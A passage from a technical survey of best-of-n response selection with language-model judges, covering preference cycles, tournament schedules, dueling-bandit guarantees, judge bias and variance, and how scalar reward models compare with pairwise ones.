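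- Every bad response loses to all the good ones, so it can only beat other bad responses and has at most B − 1 wins.

The verdicts among the good responses can form any number of cycles, and so can those among the bad ones. No cycle can contain both kinds of response, because some bad response in it would have to beat a good one, which the assumption rules out.

The lemma applies to Chen and colleagues' first example if the judge compares each pair enough times. The correct response then has the most wins, although Wrong 1 has the highest average win rate.

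A knockout or a sequential pass gives the same guarantee as a round robin but uses only n − 1 comparisons. If every good response beats every bad one, the top cycle contains only good responses, so either method returns a good one.

The assumption is demanding, however, because one error can change the result. If the pool's only good response loses to a bad one, that bad response can have the most wins. Hanneke and colleagues study a judge that learns from labelled examples, and they account for the possibility of an error on any pair. If one response in five is good and the overall failure rate must stay below 5%, their argument uses 19 responses, which form 171 pairs. The probability that the judge chooses a bad response over a good one on a random pair must then be below about 1 in 6,800. The number of training examples in their theorem grows roughly with the square of the pool size.

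A mathematical problem or a programming task with tests already defines which responses are good, and any correct response will do. There is no such definition for the tone of a letter or the style of a story. A developer could set a minimum standard and call every response that meets it good, but the lemma would only guarantee a response that meets that standard. If A, B and C are acceptable and D is not, the lemma rules out D but does not determine which response in the cycle is chosen. If the standard is raised so that only A meets it, the lemma does not apply, because C beats A.

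### Guarantees from dueling bandits

Researchers studied noisy comparisons as *dueling bandits* before language models became judges. An algorithm picks two options, observes which one wins, and uses the results so far to decide what to compare next. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) groups these algorithms by their assumptions about the preference matrix.

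Two common assumptions concern any three responses a, b and c, ranked in that order:

- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: P(a ≻ c) is at least as large as both P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ c).
- The *stochastic triangle inequality*: P(a ≻ c) exceeds one half by no more than the sum of the amounts by which P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ c) exceed it.

Suppose a beats b with probability 0.6 and b beats c with probability 0.7. Then a must beat c with probability at least 0.7 under strong stochastic transitivity, and at most 0.8 under the stochastic triangle inequality. Bradley-Terry gives 0.78. *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2020) notes that Bradley-Terry always satisfies both conditions.

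Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, use a modified knockout to find a nearly best response under these conditions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the response it returns wins against every other response with probability at least 1/2 − ε. Results of this kind are called *PAC* guarantees, for "probably approximately correct". The number of comparisons is at most a constant multiple of

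(n/ε²) · ln(1/δ)

No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The number of comparisons grows only in proportion to n, but small margins require many comparisons. For 64 responses with ε and δ both set to 0.05, the formula gives about 77,000, before multiplying by the constant.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues also describe a sequential method that assumes only strong stochastic transitivity and uses a number of comparisons proportional to n. It compares the current favourite with a new response repeatedly until one is clearly better, then drops the other. This repetition makes it much less likely than the simple sequential pass to drop a good favourite.

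A cycle violates strong stochastic transitivity because it leaves no consistent order of the responses. In the pool of A, B, C and D, the bracket that starts with A against C and B against D returns B if each match has enough judge calls. But B beats A only 10% of the time, 0.40 below one half, so the guarantee fails for any ε below 0.40.

Strong stochastic transitivity also means that three responses, compared with one independent call per pair, can form a cycle at most 25% of the time, even if the error rates differ between pairs. The 34% rate for A, B and C is therefore too high to be explained by random errors around a ranking, if those errors satisfy this condition.

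The average win rate has a guarantee that does not require the judge's preferences to be transitive. Comparing a response with a random opponent gives one noisy observation of its average win rate, so algorithms for ordinary numerical rewards can find a response whose win rate is within ε of the highest. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report that, for a fixed ε, the number of comparisons this takes is proportional to n.

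Choosing by average win rate can be an inefficient way to find the best response when there is a true order. Ren and colleagues consider a case where the better response in any pair wins with probability 2/3. With 64 responses, the average win rates of the best two differ by only about 0.005, even though the best wins two-thirds of direct comparisons with the second best. The number of comparisons needed to separate them by average win rate grows at least as fast as n².

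All these results assume that repeated comparisons are independent draws with a fixed probability. This assumption poorly describes a judge at a low temperature, where 20 calls may provide little more information than one.

### Extra calls reduce variance more than bias

In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a judge's error remains after many calls. Models judged their own solutions to mathematics problems, programming tasks and puzzles, with 128 solutions per problem.

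Their method, SCORPIO, uses groups where a tournament would use matches:

1. Shuffle the pool and divide it into groups of four.
2. Have the judge read each group in one call and score all four solutions.
3. Repeat with new random groups.
4. Average each solution's scores and return the one with the highest average.

A round takes 32 calls for 128 solutions. A solution's score can depend on the rest of its group, so scoring in groups is still a form of comparison, although the final averages always form a single ranking.

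For each pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, let p be the probability that a complete run ranks the incorrect one at least as high. Buvanesh and colleagues divide this error into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. A pair that the method ranks wrongly half the time contributes 0.25 to each, and one that it ranks wrongly 90% of the time contributes 0.81 to the squared bias and 0.09 to the variance. If the variance falls and the squared bias does not, the rankings are becoming more consistent, but some are consistently wrong. Cycles among correct solutions do not affect either measure.

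Buvanesh and colleagues estimated the bias and variance from 20 independent runs, using Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B. Variance kept falling with more scoring rounds. Bias fell at first and then levelled off, because averaging corrects only those pairs in which the correct solution has the higher expected score. Between 10 and 20 rounds, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias accounted for 66% to 87% of the ranking error. With unlimited rounds, its share would be 91% to 99% if the variance continued to follow the fitted curve.

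The remaining bias limits how well the method can select a response. Across both models and the three types of task, SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below the share of problems for which the pool contained a correct solution. The gap was still about 9 points with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, making eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Buvanesh and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to the order of the solutions may be part of this bias, but did not measure it. SCORPIO shuffles the solutions before each round, so a simple preference for one position should mostly average out.

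They also tested random pairing against pairing solutions with similar scores, as *V1* does. To make the comparison fair, they reduced SCORPIO's groups to two solutions each, so that both methods showed the judge one pair at a time. Random pairing reduced variance faster for the same amount of compute, probably because solutions with similar scores are harder to tell apart, so the verdicts change more between runs. However, *V1*'s matched pairs gave lower bias than SCORPIO on the programming tasks.

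A judge that reads several solutions together can avoid some errors that repeated scoring cannot remove. One problem was to find the smallest possible value of a product. The answer was 1/576, but 67 of the 128 solutions gave 576, based on the mistaken assumption that three positive numbers were all greater than 1. The judge gave one of these solutions 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 attempts when scoring it alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 when scoring it in random groups of four. Larger groups are not always better, because groups of eight increased the bias on programming tasks.

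A different judge can also reduce the bias. Using GPT-OSS-20B instead of Qwen3.5-4B to judge Qwen's solutions raised the accuracy of the selected solutions from 67.6% to 75.0% in mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% in programming. GPT-OSS-20B is a stronger model, which probably explains part of the gain. But judges with similar overall bias can make different errors. On the programming tasks, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B had nearly the same squared bias, yet 6.2% of the pairs were ranked correctly only by Qwen and 7.7% only by Gemma.

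## How often judges cycle and how much the winner changes

A measured cycle rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for a judge that has no preferences. A judge that tosses a fair coin for each pair forms a cycle on 25% of triples (sets of three responses).

In a pool of n, a given response beats all n − 1 others with probability 1/2^(n−1). Two responses cannot both do this, so the n probabilities add up, and the pool has no Condorcet winner with probability

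1 − n/2^(n−1)

| Pool size | Triples | Average number of cyclic triples | Pools with a cycle | Pools without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 6 | 20 | 5 | 98% | 81% |
| 8 | 56 | 14 | >99% | 94% |

A pool can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner, if the cycle is among responses that the winner beats. The last column matters most for a knockout with fixed verdicts, because a Condorcet winner wins however the bracket is drawn.

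If the judge never declares a tie, checking every set of three responses is enough to tell whether its preferences contain a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. Otherwise A beats C, and A, C and D form one. By the same argument, any longer cycle also contains three responses that form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this fact to prove that scores can reproduce the direction of every preference if and only if no three responses form a cycle.

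If the judge can also call a tie, a triple has 27 possible patterns of verdicts, and 14 of them contradict every ranking, even one that allows ties. Two of the 14 are cycles, and the other 12 contain at least one tie, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. A judge that picked win, tie or loss at random would contradict itself on 52% of triples, so a rate that includes ties is not comparable with the 25% for cycles. *TrustJudge* (2025) found that most contradictions in pairwise judging came from ties.

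### Knockouts with five verifiers

Guan and Du measured how often judges contradict themselves and how much the bracket affects the result. Their method, Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments, runs a knockout among eight solutions to a problem. Five prompted models, called aspect verifiers, vote on each match, each comparing the two solutions on one aspect, such as logical soundness, domain knowledge or the number of mistakes. A verifier can abstain, and a coin toss settles a tied vote. Each verifier compares the pair in both orders, so a match takes 10 judge calls and a bracket takes 70.

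Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions. Smaller models judged them: Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini's solutions and GPT-5-mini for the rest. The problems came from five sets:

- 150 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition
- 93 problems from HMMT, a harder one
- 300 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge
- 300 chess games in which the model must complete a legal move
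- 300 chess positions in which it must find the best move, scored in pawns by a chess engine

The table gives the results for GPT-5.2, with percentages of correct answers in the first four columns. In "Approval votes", the same verifiers each approve or reject a solution without seeing another. In "Generic questions", the judge runs a knockout and answers "which solution is better?" five times per match.

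| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Legal moves | Best moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.7 | 1.87 |
| Reward model | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 | 1.67 |
| Approval votes | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 | 1.86 |
| Knockout, generic questions | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 | 1.52 |
| Knockout, five aspects | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 | 1.98 |

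Across the three models, the knockout with aspects did best in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Gemini on legal moves, where the most common answer was right 99.0% of the time and the knockout 98.7%.

Approval votes are a fairer baseline for the knockout than the reward model, which has only 8 billion parameters and differs from the verifiers in many other ways. Guan and Du computed 95% confidence intervals for the knockout's lead over approval votes with Gemini and GPT-5.2. The interval was entirely above zero in seven of ten cases, but not on HMMT for either model. The knockout also processes up to about four times as many input tokens as approval voting.

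Comparison alone did not produce these gains. The knockout with generic questions did worse than approval votes in nine of the ten cases, although it used as many judge calls as the knockout with aspects. Asking the generic question five times per match instead of once raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points. Guan and Du suggest that repeated answers from one judge share errors, while verifiers that check different aspects make different ones.

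### Contradictions among the verifiers

Guan and Du measured how often each verifier's preferences among three solutions were intransitive. The rate ranged from 2.5% of triples, for Gemini 2.5 Flash checking logical soundness, to 10.8%, for GPT-5-mini checking edge cases.

Guan and Du do not specify how they treated "no preference" verdicts in this count, so some of the contradictions may involve ties instead of cycles. A verifier that abstained on all three pairs would count as transitive if abstentions were treated as ties. Some contradictions may also come from the coin tosses the method uses when a verifier's two verdicts disagree.

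If only 5% of triples are cyclic, a pool of eight responses still has 2.8 cyclic triples on average, because it contains 56 triples. These may be concentrated in a few pools, since one inconsistent verdict can create several. If a judge ranks eight responses consistently except that the worst beats the best, those two form a cycle with each of the other six. A pool of eight can contain at most 20 cyclic triples, so an average of 2.8 means that at least 14% of pools contain a cycle.

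The earlier model of random errors around a true order gives a rough estimate of how many pools would lack a Condorcet winner. With an error rate of e, a triple is cyclic with probability e(1 − e), and the response in kth place is the Condorcet winner with probability e^(k−1) · (1 − e)^(n−k). Adding the second probability over all n responses gives the share of pools that have a Condorcet winner. The first and third rows use the verifiers' lowest and highest error rates, and the last row uses 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss.

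| Cyclic triples | Error rate e | Cyclic triples per pool of 8 | Pools of 8 without a Condorcet winner | Pools of 64 without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.6% | 1.4 | 14% | 80% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 2.8 | 28% | 97% |
| 10.8% | 12.3% | 6.0 | 54% | >99% |
| 25% | 50% | 14 | 94% | >99% |

Pool size matters a lot because the best response has to win more comparisons in a larger pool. Real judges make more errors when responses are similar in quality, so the true shares could be quite different.

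The measured rates are also for single verifiers, but a majority of five verifiers decides each match. A majority can cycle even if every verifier is transitive, as in the earlier example of accuracy, clarity and brevity. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found majority cycles between language models on 51 of 57 test topics when they used three metrics, such as accuracy and speed, as voters.

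If five transitive verifiers ranked three responses independently and at random, their majority vote would form a cycle 6.9% of the time. Real verifiers agree more than random ones, which makes majority cycles less likely, but abstentions and tied votes add noise. The vote could therefore cycle more or less often than a typical verifier does.

### Changing the bracket or the schedule

Guan and Du drew five random brackets for each problem and compared the scores. The table shows the lowest and highest scores for GPT-5.2's solutions.

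| Problem set | Lowest of five brackets | Highest of five brackets | Approval votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 80.7 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| HMMT | 36.6 | 40.9 | 36.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.3 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| Legal moves | 68.7 | 71.3 | 62.0 |
| Best moves | 1.98 | 2.10 | 1.86 |

The range is usually smaller than the knockout's lead over approval votes, but on HMMT the worst bracket only matched approval votes. Guan and Du say the ranges are small because most pools contain several correct solutions, so if a bad draw eliminates one, another can still win.

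The knockout can return different responses from run to run even when its accuracy is steady, because replacing one correct solution with another leaves the accuracy unchanged. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, where the final answer is the same. In creative writing or advice, the user could receive a very different text of similar quality.

Changes on different problems can also cancel out in the total. On legal moves, the best and worst brackets differed by 8 problems out of 300. Five draws would typically differ by this much if about 47 problems each had an even chance of a right or wrong answer. The number of correct answers would then have a standard deviation of √47/2, or 3.4, and the expected range of five draws is about 2.3 standard deviations, or 8 problems. Five brackets are too few for a precise estimate, but a range of under 3 points in accuracy is compatible with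 the draw determining whether the answer is correct on about one problem in six. Guan and Du do not report rerun agreement, which would measure the changes directly.

Liu and colleagues, who rank responses by merge sort, ran their method ten times with different random seeds. The correlation between its rankings and human ratings had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points for summaries and 2.2 to 3.2 for stories. The top response can change from run to run even when the correlation stays steady, as it can when accuracy stays steady.

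Guan and Du also compared several schedules on the chess tasks, using eight solutions and five verifiers as before.

| Schedule | Matches | Legal moves, GPT-5.2 | Legal moves, Gemini | Best moves, GPT-5.2 | Best moves, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0 | 98.7 | 1.98 | 0.17 |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3 | 99.0 | 1.91 | 0.19 |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3 | 98.0 | 1.94 | 0.17 |
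| Round robin, most wins | 28 | 75.7 | – | – | – |

Double elimination and Swiss rounds made little difference. For Gemini on best moves, both scores fall within the five knockout brackets' range of 0.13 to 0.21.

The round robin made more difference. Guan and Du ran it on GPT-5.2's solutions to all 300 legal-move problems and chose each winner by the Copeland rule. The chosen solution was right on 75.7% of the problems, 4.3 points more than with the best of the five knockout brackets. Guan and Du conclude that a knockout captures most of the information in the full set of comparisons. A single solution is right 57.3% of the time, and the knockout achieves 69% of the round robin's improvement over that.

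The gap between the knockout and the round robin looks larger when measured by failures. The pool contained a correct solution on 80% of the problems. The knockout failed to select one on 30 of these problems and the round robin on 13, so comparing every pair removed more than half of the selection failures. The round robin took 280 judge calls per problem, compared with 70 for the knockout.

Cycles may not be the reason for this improvement. The verifiers' majority picked the correct solution in 87.9% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. If errors are independent across matches, the only correct solution in a pool of eight wins all three of its knockout matches with probability 0.879³, or 68%. In a round robin, it can lose one match and still have the most wins.

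The same 28 verdicts per pool could show how common cycles were in the majority vote, but Guan and Du report only the accuracy. When there are no ties, the win totals are enough to count them. Every triple without a cycle contains exactly one response that beats the other two, and a response with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. The number of cyclic triples is therefore

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σᵢ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

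In the pool of A, B, C and D, the totals are 2, 2, 2 and 0, which gives 4 − 3 = 1.

### Responses to everyday instructions

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* used more open-ended tasks. It took responses from three models to each of the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a set of varied requests, and had GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-3.5-Turbo compare every pair. The judge compared each pair four times, twice in each order, and the study averaged the resulting probabilities. It treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

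The study repeated the count without this tie range. An average is rarely exactly 0.5, so almost every remaining contradiction is a cycle. The table shows the share of instructions with a contradiction.

| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
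| One ahead of two similar models | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two similar models ahead of one | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All similar | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

When no pair is tied, three responses lack a Condorcet winner exactly when they form a cycle. The columns without ties therefore also show the share of these three-response pools with no Condorcet winner, which is at most 2.9%, compared with 25% if each comparison were decided by a coin toss.

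GPT-3.5-Turbo shows why a low cycle rate is not evidence of a good judge. Position bias affected its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions, and averaging over both orders moved many of its probabilities close to one half. These counted as ties, which led to many contradictions. When probabilities near one half no longer counted as ties, it had almost as few cycles as GPT-4-Turbo. The study suggests that its verdicts then depended on other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, which never produces a cycle if the judge always follows it.

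Position bias also accounts for most of GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions. When the three models were similar, swapping the order of the responses left the direction of every verdict unchanged on 217 instructions, and only one of these had a contradiction. The other 588 had 67 contradictions, 22 of which remained without the tie range. The study concludes that position bias is not the only cause, but for these models that conclusion is based on a single instruction. Judging both orders, instead of one chosen at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44%.

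Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before its verdict made its verdicts change less often when the two responses were swapped, but contradictions between verdicts rose from 68 to 153 with the tie range and from 23 to 47 without it. A checklist of criteria lowered the count slightly with the tie range, from 68 to 64, and left it at 23 without it.

The study's second measure detects inconsistencies even when there is no cycle. For each pair, it predicts the win probability from the other two comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula, then measures how far the actual probability is from that prediction. In the earlier chain of odds, the formula predicts that A beats C with probability 0.93, so an actual probability of 0.60 would count as a deviation even though the three responses have a clear order. GPT-3.5-Turbo's deviations were about 0.26, about twice GPT-4-Turbo's 0.11 to 0.14.

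Although some responses formed cycles, the study found no cycle among any three of the 20 models when it averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions. When it used one randomly chosen call per pair instead of four, it found a cycle among Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus. Averaging over hundreds of instructions helps when ranking models because it hides the few on which the responses form a cycle. But best-of-n has to choose a response to one prompt, and verdicts on other prompts cannot resolve a cycle there.

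### Larger pools and samples from one model

In one experiment in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o contradicted itself on 2.0% of triples. The experiment used a five-point preference scale and counted some patterns with ties as contradictions. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured pools of four responses instead and reports that 5% to 9% contained a cycle, with 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, although another part of the paper gives a maximum of 6.7%. If a coin toss decided each comparison, 63% of pools of four would contain a cycle.

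If there are no ties, a pool of four with a cycle has one or two cyclic triples among its four. If 5% to 9% of pools have a cycle, then 1.3% to 4.5% of triples are cyclic, and at most 9% of pools lack a Condorcet winner. These limits are approximate because about 8% of the verdicts were ties.

Liu and colleagues attribute the cycles mainly to random errors. This conclusion follows from the assumptions of their error model, and the cycle rate alone is not enough to confirm it.

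Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest match to best-of-n in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They sampled six answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash to each of 650 questions and had each judge compare all 15 pairs in both orders. Judges were roughly three times as inconsistent on these answers, which were close in quality, as on a second set from six models of very different ability. The rates for AlpacaEval, where every response came from a different model, may therefore be too low for a pool sampled from one model.

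Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. When judges wrote their own criteria first, the share of pairs whose verdict changed with the order of the two responses fell by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues also tested six models fine-tuned as judges, and fine-tuning improved consistency in most cases.

Their second measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. It reflects both cycles and position bias, because a pair whose two verdicts disagree needs at least one change even without a cycle. Human judges' verdicts on the harder tasks needed 6.5 changes on average. These judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 33% of pairs, or about 5 of the 15, so cycles and contradictory ties account for at most about 1.5 of those changes.

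## What a scalar score guarantees and comparisons do not

If a pairwise judge always gives the same verdict on a pair, never declares a tie and never produces verdicts that form a cycle, its verdicts rank the responses in any pool. Numbering the responses from worst to best then gives scores that reproduce every verdict. Best-of-n with those scores, a knockout, a sequential pass and a round robin all return the top response. With 64 responses, the round robin makes 1,953 more comparisons than the knockout to reach the same result.

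Conversely, any scalar reward model without ties can act as a pairwise judge by preferring the response with the higher score. A knockout tournament with that judge returns the same response as best-of-n with the scores themselves.

Real judges depart from this ideal because their preferences sometimes form cycles and their verdicts can change between calls. Scalar and pairwise models can also learn different things from the same data.

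Noise affects a scalar reward model less than a pairwise judge because the model normally gives a response the same score every time. If a pairwise judge picks the better response in 70% of single calls, the best of 64 responses wins all six of its knockout matches only 12% of the time. A scalar model's scores can be wrong, but as long as they don't change, the same response wins each time. The guarantees below are therefore about a response's rank by those scores, which may differ from its true quality.

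### Beating a fresh sample

The response with the highest scalar score among n samples beats a new response from the same reference policy with probability n/(n + 1), if no scores tie. All n + 1 responses come from the same policy, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The new response therefore scores highest with probability 1/(n + 1), and otherwise the selected response beats it.

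Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the win rate against a single sample from the reference policy is at most n/(n + 1), and that ties lower it. If the reference policy produces the top-scoring response with probability ε, the win rate levels off at 1 − ε/2 as n grows, because the single sample is sometimes that same response and a tie counts as half a win. With two equally likely responses, the win rate never exceeds 75%.

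A cycle in the judge's preferences can remove the whole gain from selection. Suppose that the reference policy produces three types of response, A, B and C, equally often, and that the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A but is indifferent between two responses of the same type. Whichever type is selected, a fresh sample is equally likely to be the type it beats, the type that beats it, or the same type. The selected response therefore wins half the time, and no selection rule can do better, however large the pool.

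| Pool size | No ties | Three types in a ranking | Three types in a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 65% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 76% | 50% |
| 8 | 89% | 82% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | 83% | 50% |

The third column separates the effect of ties from the effect of the cycle. Three ranked types also produce many ties, but selection still raises the win rate to 83%.

Most cycles do less damage, because the policy also produces responses that lose to every member of the cycle. If it produces A, B, C and D from the earlier four-response pool equally often, and the judge always returns the more likely verdict, then A, B and C each beat a fresh sample 62.5% of the time. If the four formed a ranking, the top response would win 87.5% of the time.

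The argument with a held-back response also gives a guarantee when cycles are rare. Let q be the probability that n + 1 responses from the reference policy have no Condorcet winner. If they do have one, it is in the pool with probability n/(n + 1), and a knockout or the Copeland rule then returns it. For a judge with fixed verdicts,

win rate against a fresh sample ≥ (1 − q) · n/(n + 1)

At most about 9% of the four-response pools described in the previous section had no Condorcet winner. If that rate held for samples from one model, the response selected from a pool of three would win at least 68% of the time, compared with 75% for a scalar score.

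### Distance from the reference policy

Developers also want to know how much selection changes the kind of text a model produces. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, which compares the probability of each response after selection, πₙ(y), with its probability under the reference policy, π(y):

KL = average of log(πₙ(y)/π(y)) over selected responses y

Logarithms here are natural. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing. Beirami and colleagues explain that a small divergence implies the model has largely kept its original abilities.

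For scalar best-of-n, the calculation is short if no response is likely to appear twice. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below the selected one. Since u is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, selection multiplies the probability of a response at that position by n · uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

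Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which several papers treated as always exact, is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n grows. More generally, if the top response has probability ε, the divergence approaches log(1/ε).

The formula is accurate when every response is rare. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is under 0.01 when n is 64 and δ is one in a million. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same upper bound differently and derives similar bounds for other measures of divergence.

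When a rule picks one of n independent samples, the KL divergence of its output distribution from the reference policy is at most log n. This holds even for a knockout with a cyclic judge. A response can win only if it is in the pool, and the probability of that is at most n times its probability under the reference policy, so the ratio πₙ(y)/π(y) is at most n. For 64 responses, the bound is 4.16, while the scalar formula gives 3.17.

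In fact, the smaller bound also holds for every rule. The selected response can belong to a set S only if at least one of the n samples does, so

P(selected response is in S) ≤ 1 − (1 − π(S))ⁿ

Scalar best-of-n reaches this limit when S contains the highest-scoring responses. No other selection rule can concentrate its choices more on a small share of the reference policy's output, and the KL divergence increases with that concentration. Therefore, even with cyclic preferences, a selection rule's KL divergence cannot exceed log n − (n − 1)/n.

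But when the judge's preferences form a cycle, selection can change the output distribution without raising the win rate. Suppose a rule breaks a cycle among three equally likely response types by returning A whenever the pool contains it. As n grows, nearly every output is A and the KL divergence approaches log 3, or about 1.10, but the win rate against a fresh sample stays at 50%. With a scalar score, the same divergence would bring a higher win rate. Beirami and colleagues find in their examples that best-of-n achieves close to the highest possible win rate for a given divergence.

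### Removing a losing response

Removing a losing response never changes the scalar winner, because the highest score in the pool stays the highest. A system can therefore split 64 responses into eight groups, keep the best of each and then compare the eight scores. It can also stop sampling early, or add more responses later and compare them only with the current winner. In each case, it still selects the highest-scoring response it has seen.

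When the judge's preferences form a cycle, comparisons cannot guarantee that removing an unchosen response leaves the choice unchanged. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a rule returns one response and follows the judge when the pool has only two. If the rule returns A from all three, removing B makes it return C, because C beats A. The same argument works if the rule first returns B or C. The average win rate can change its choice even when the removed response loses to all the others, as deleting D showed.

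Adding a response to the pool can change the winner even if the new response doesn't win. C wins in a pool of A and C, but adding B can make A the winner. A developer who extends a pool from 32 to 64 responses may therefore find that the new winner is one of the original 32 that lost the first time.

### What a scalar model learns from a cycle

A scalar reward model trained on cyclic comparisons still gives each response one number. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit selects the response with the highest average win rate, and its scores don't show the cycle, as in the earlier round robin.

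*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the equivalent result for reward learning. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who made a comparison or which criterion they used. With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and a model free to give any response any score, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by average win rate.

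The opponents in this average come from the training data, not from the pool. A trained scorer keeps its choice between A and C when D leaves the pool, but the choice may still depend on how common responses like D were during training. Suppose the training comparisons draw A, B and C equally often, and D with probability w. Counting a response against itself as half a win, A's average win rate is 0.60 for any w, and C's is

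0.50 + 0.45w

The scorer therefore learns to prefer C if responses like D make up more than 22% of the training responses, and A if they make up less. Its later selections are stable, but they depend on how the training data was collected.

A perfectly symmetrical cycle gives all three responses the same score. With a limited number of comparisons, chance makes the fitted scores slightly different. The scorer then returns the same response in every rerun, so its rerun agreement is 1 even though the choice was arbitrary.

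The result also depends on how developers prepare the labels. According to Halpern and colleagues, many replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This turns the ranking by win rate into a ranking by Copeland score, under which A, B and C tie.

The theorem also does not describe every trained reward model. A real model uses the same parameters to score all responses, so it cannot adjust each score separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Training fits the weights to the comparisons as a whole, and the unanimous pair may have little influence on them. Ranking by average win rate would never reverse such a pair.

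Some information is missing from comparisons whether or not they form a cycle. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from mostly high-income students and so gives less information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users slightly prefer an answer without this information, by 0.1 on a utility scale, and 20% prefer an answer with it by 1.0. Including it gives the higher average utility:

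0.2 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12

Suppose 80% of raters slightly prefer response A to response B, but the other 20% prefer B so strongly that it has the higher average utility. Comparisons record only the majority for A, so a scalar model trained on them and an accurate pairwise judge would both choose A. A scalar model trained on numerical ratings by least-squares regression would instead learn the average utilities and choose B. A scalar score can therefore preserve the strength of preferences, but only if its training data contain that information.

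### Learning scores or learning every pair

A pairwise model can represent preferences that no score can, but it may need more data to learn them. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, illustrate this with K responses to one prompt and m independent labels for each pair. They assume that a scalar truth exists and that it determines preferences by a simple linear rule:

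P(i ≻ j) = 1/2 + rᵢ − rⱼ

The rewards r add up to zero, and each lies between −1/4 and 1/4. An unrestricted preference model estimates every pair separately, as the share of its m labels that favour response i. A reward model instead estimates

rᵢ = (1/K) · Σⱼ (share of labels favouring i over j − 1/2)

and uses the differences between these rewards to predict each pair. Every estimate of rᵢ combines, or *pools*, the labels from K − 1 pairs, so random errors partly cancel.

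With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error on any pair is at most

- unrestricted model: √(log(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2m))
- reward model: √(2(K − 1) · log(2K/δ) / (mK²))

The bound for the unrestricted model is larger by a factor of order √K. The table gives both bounds for 100 labels per pair and 95% confidence.

| Responses | Unrestricted model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
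| 16 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

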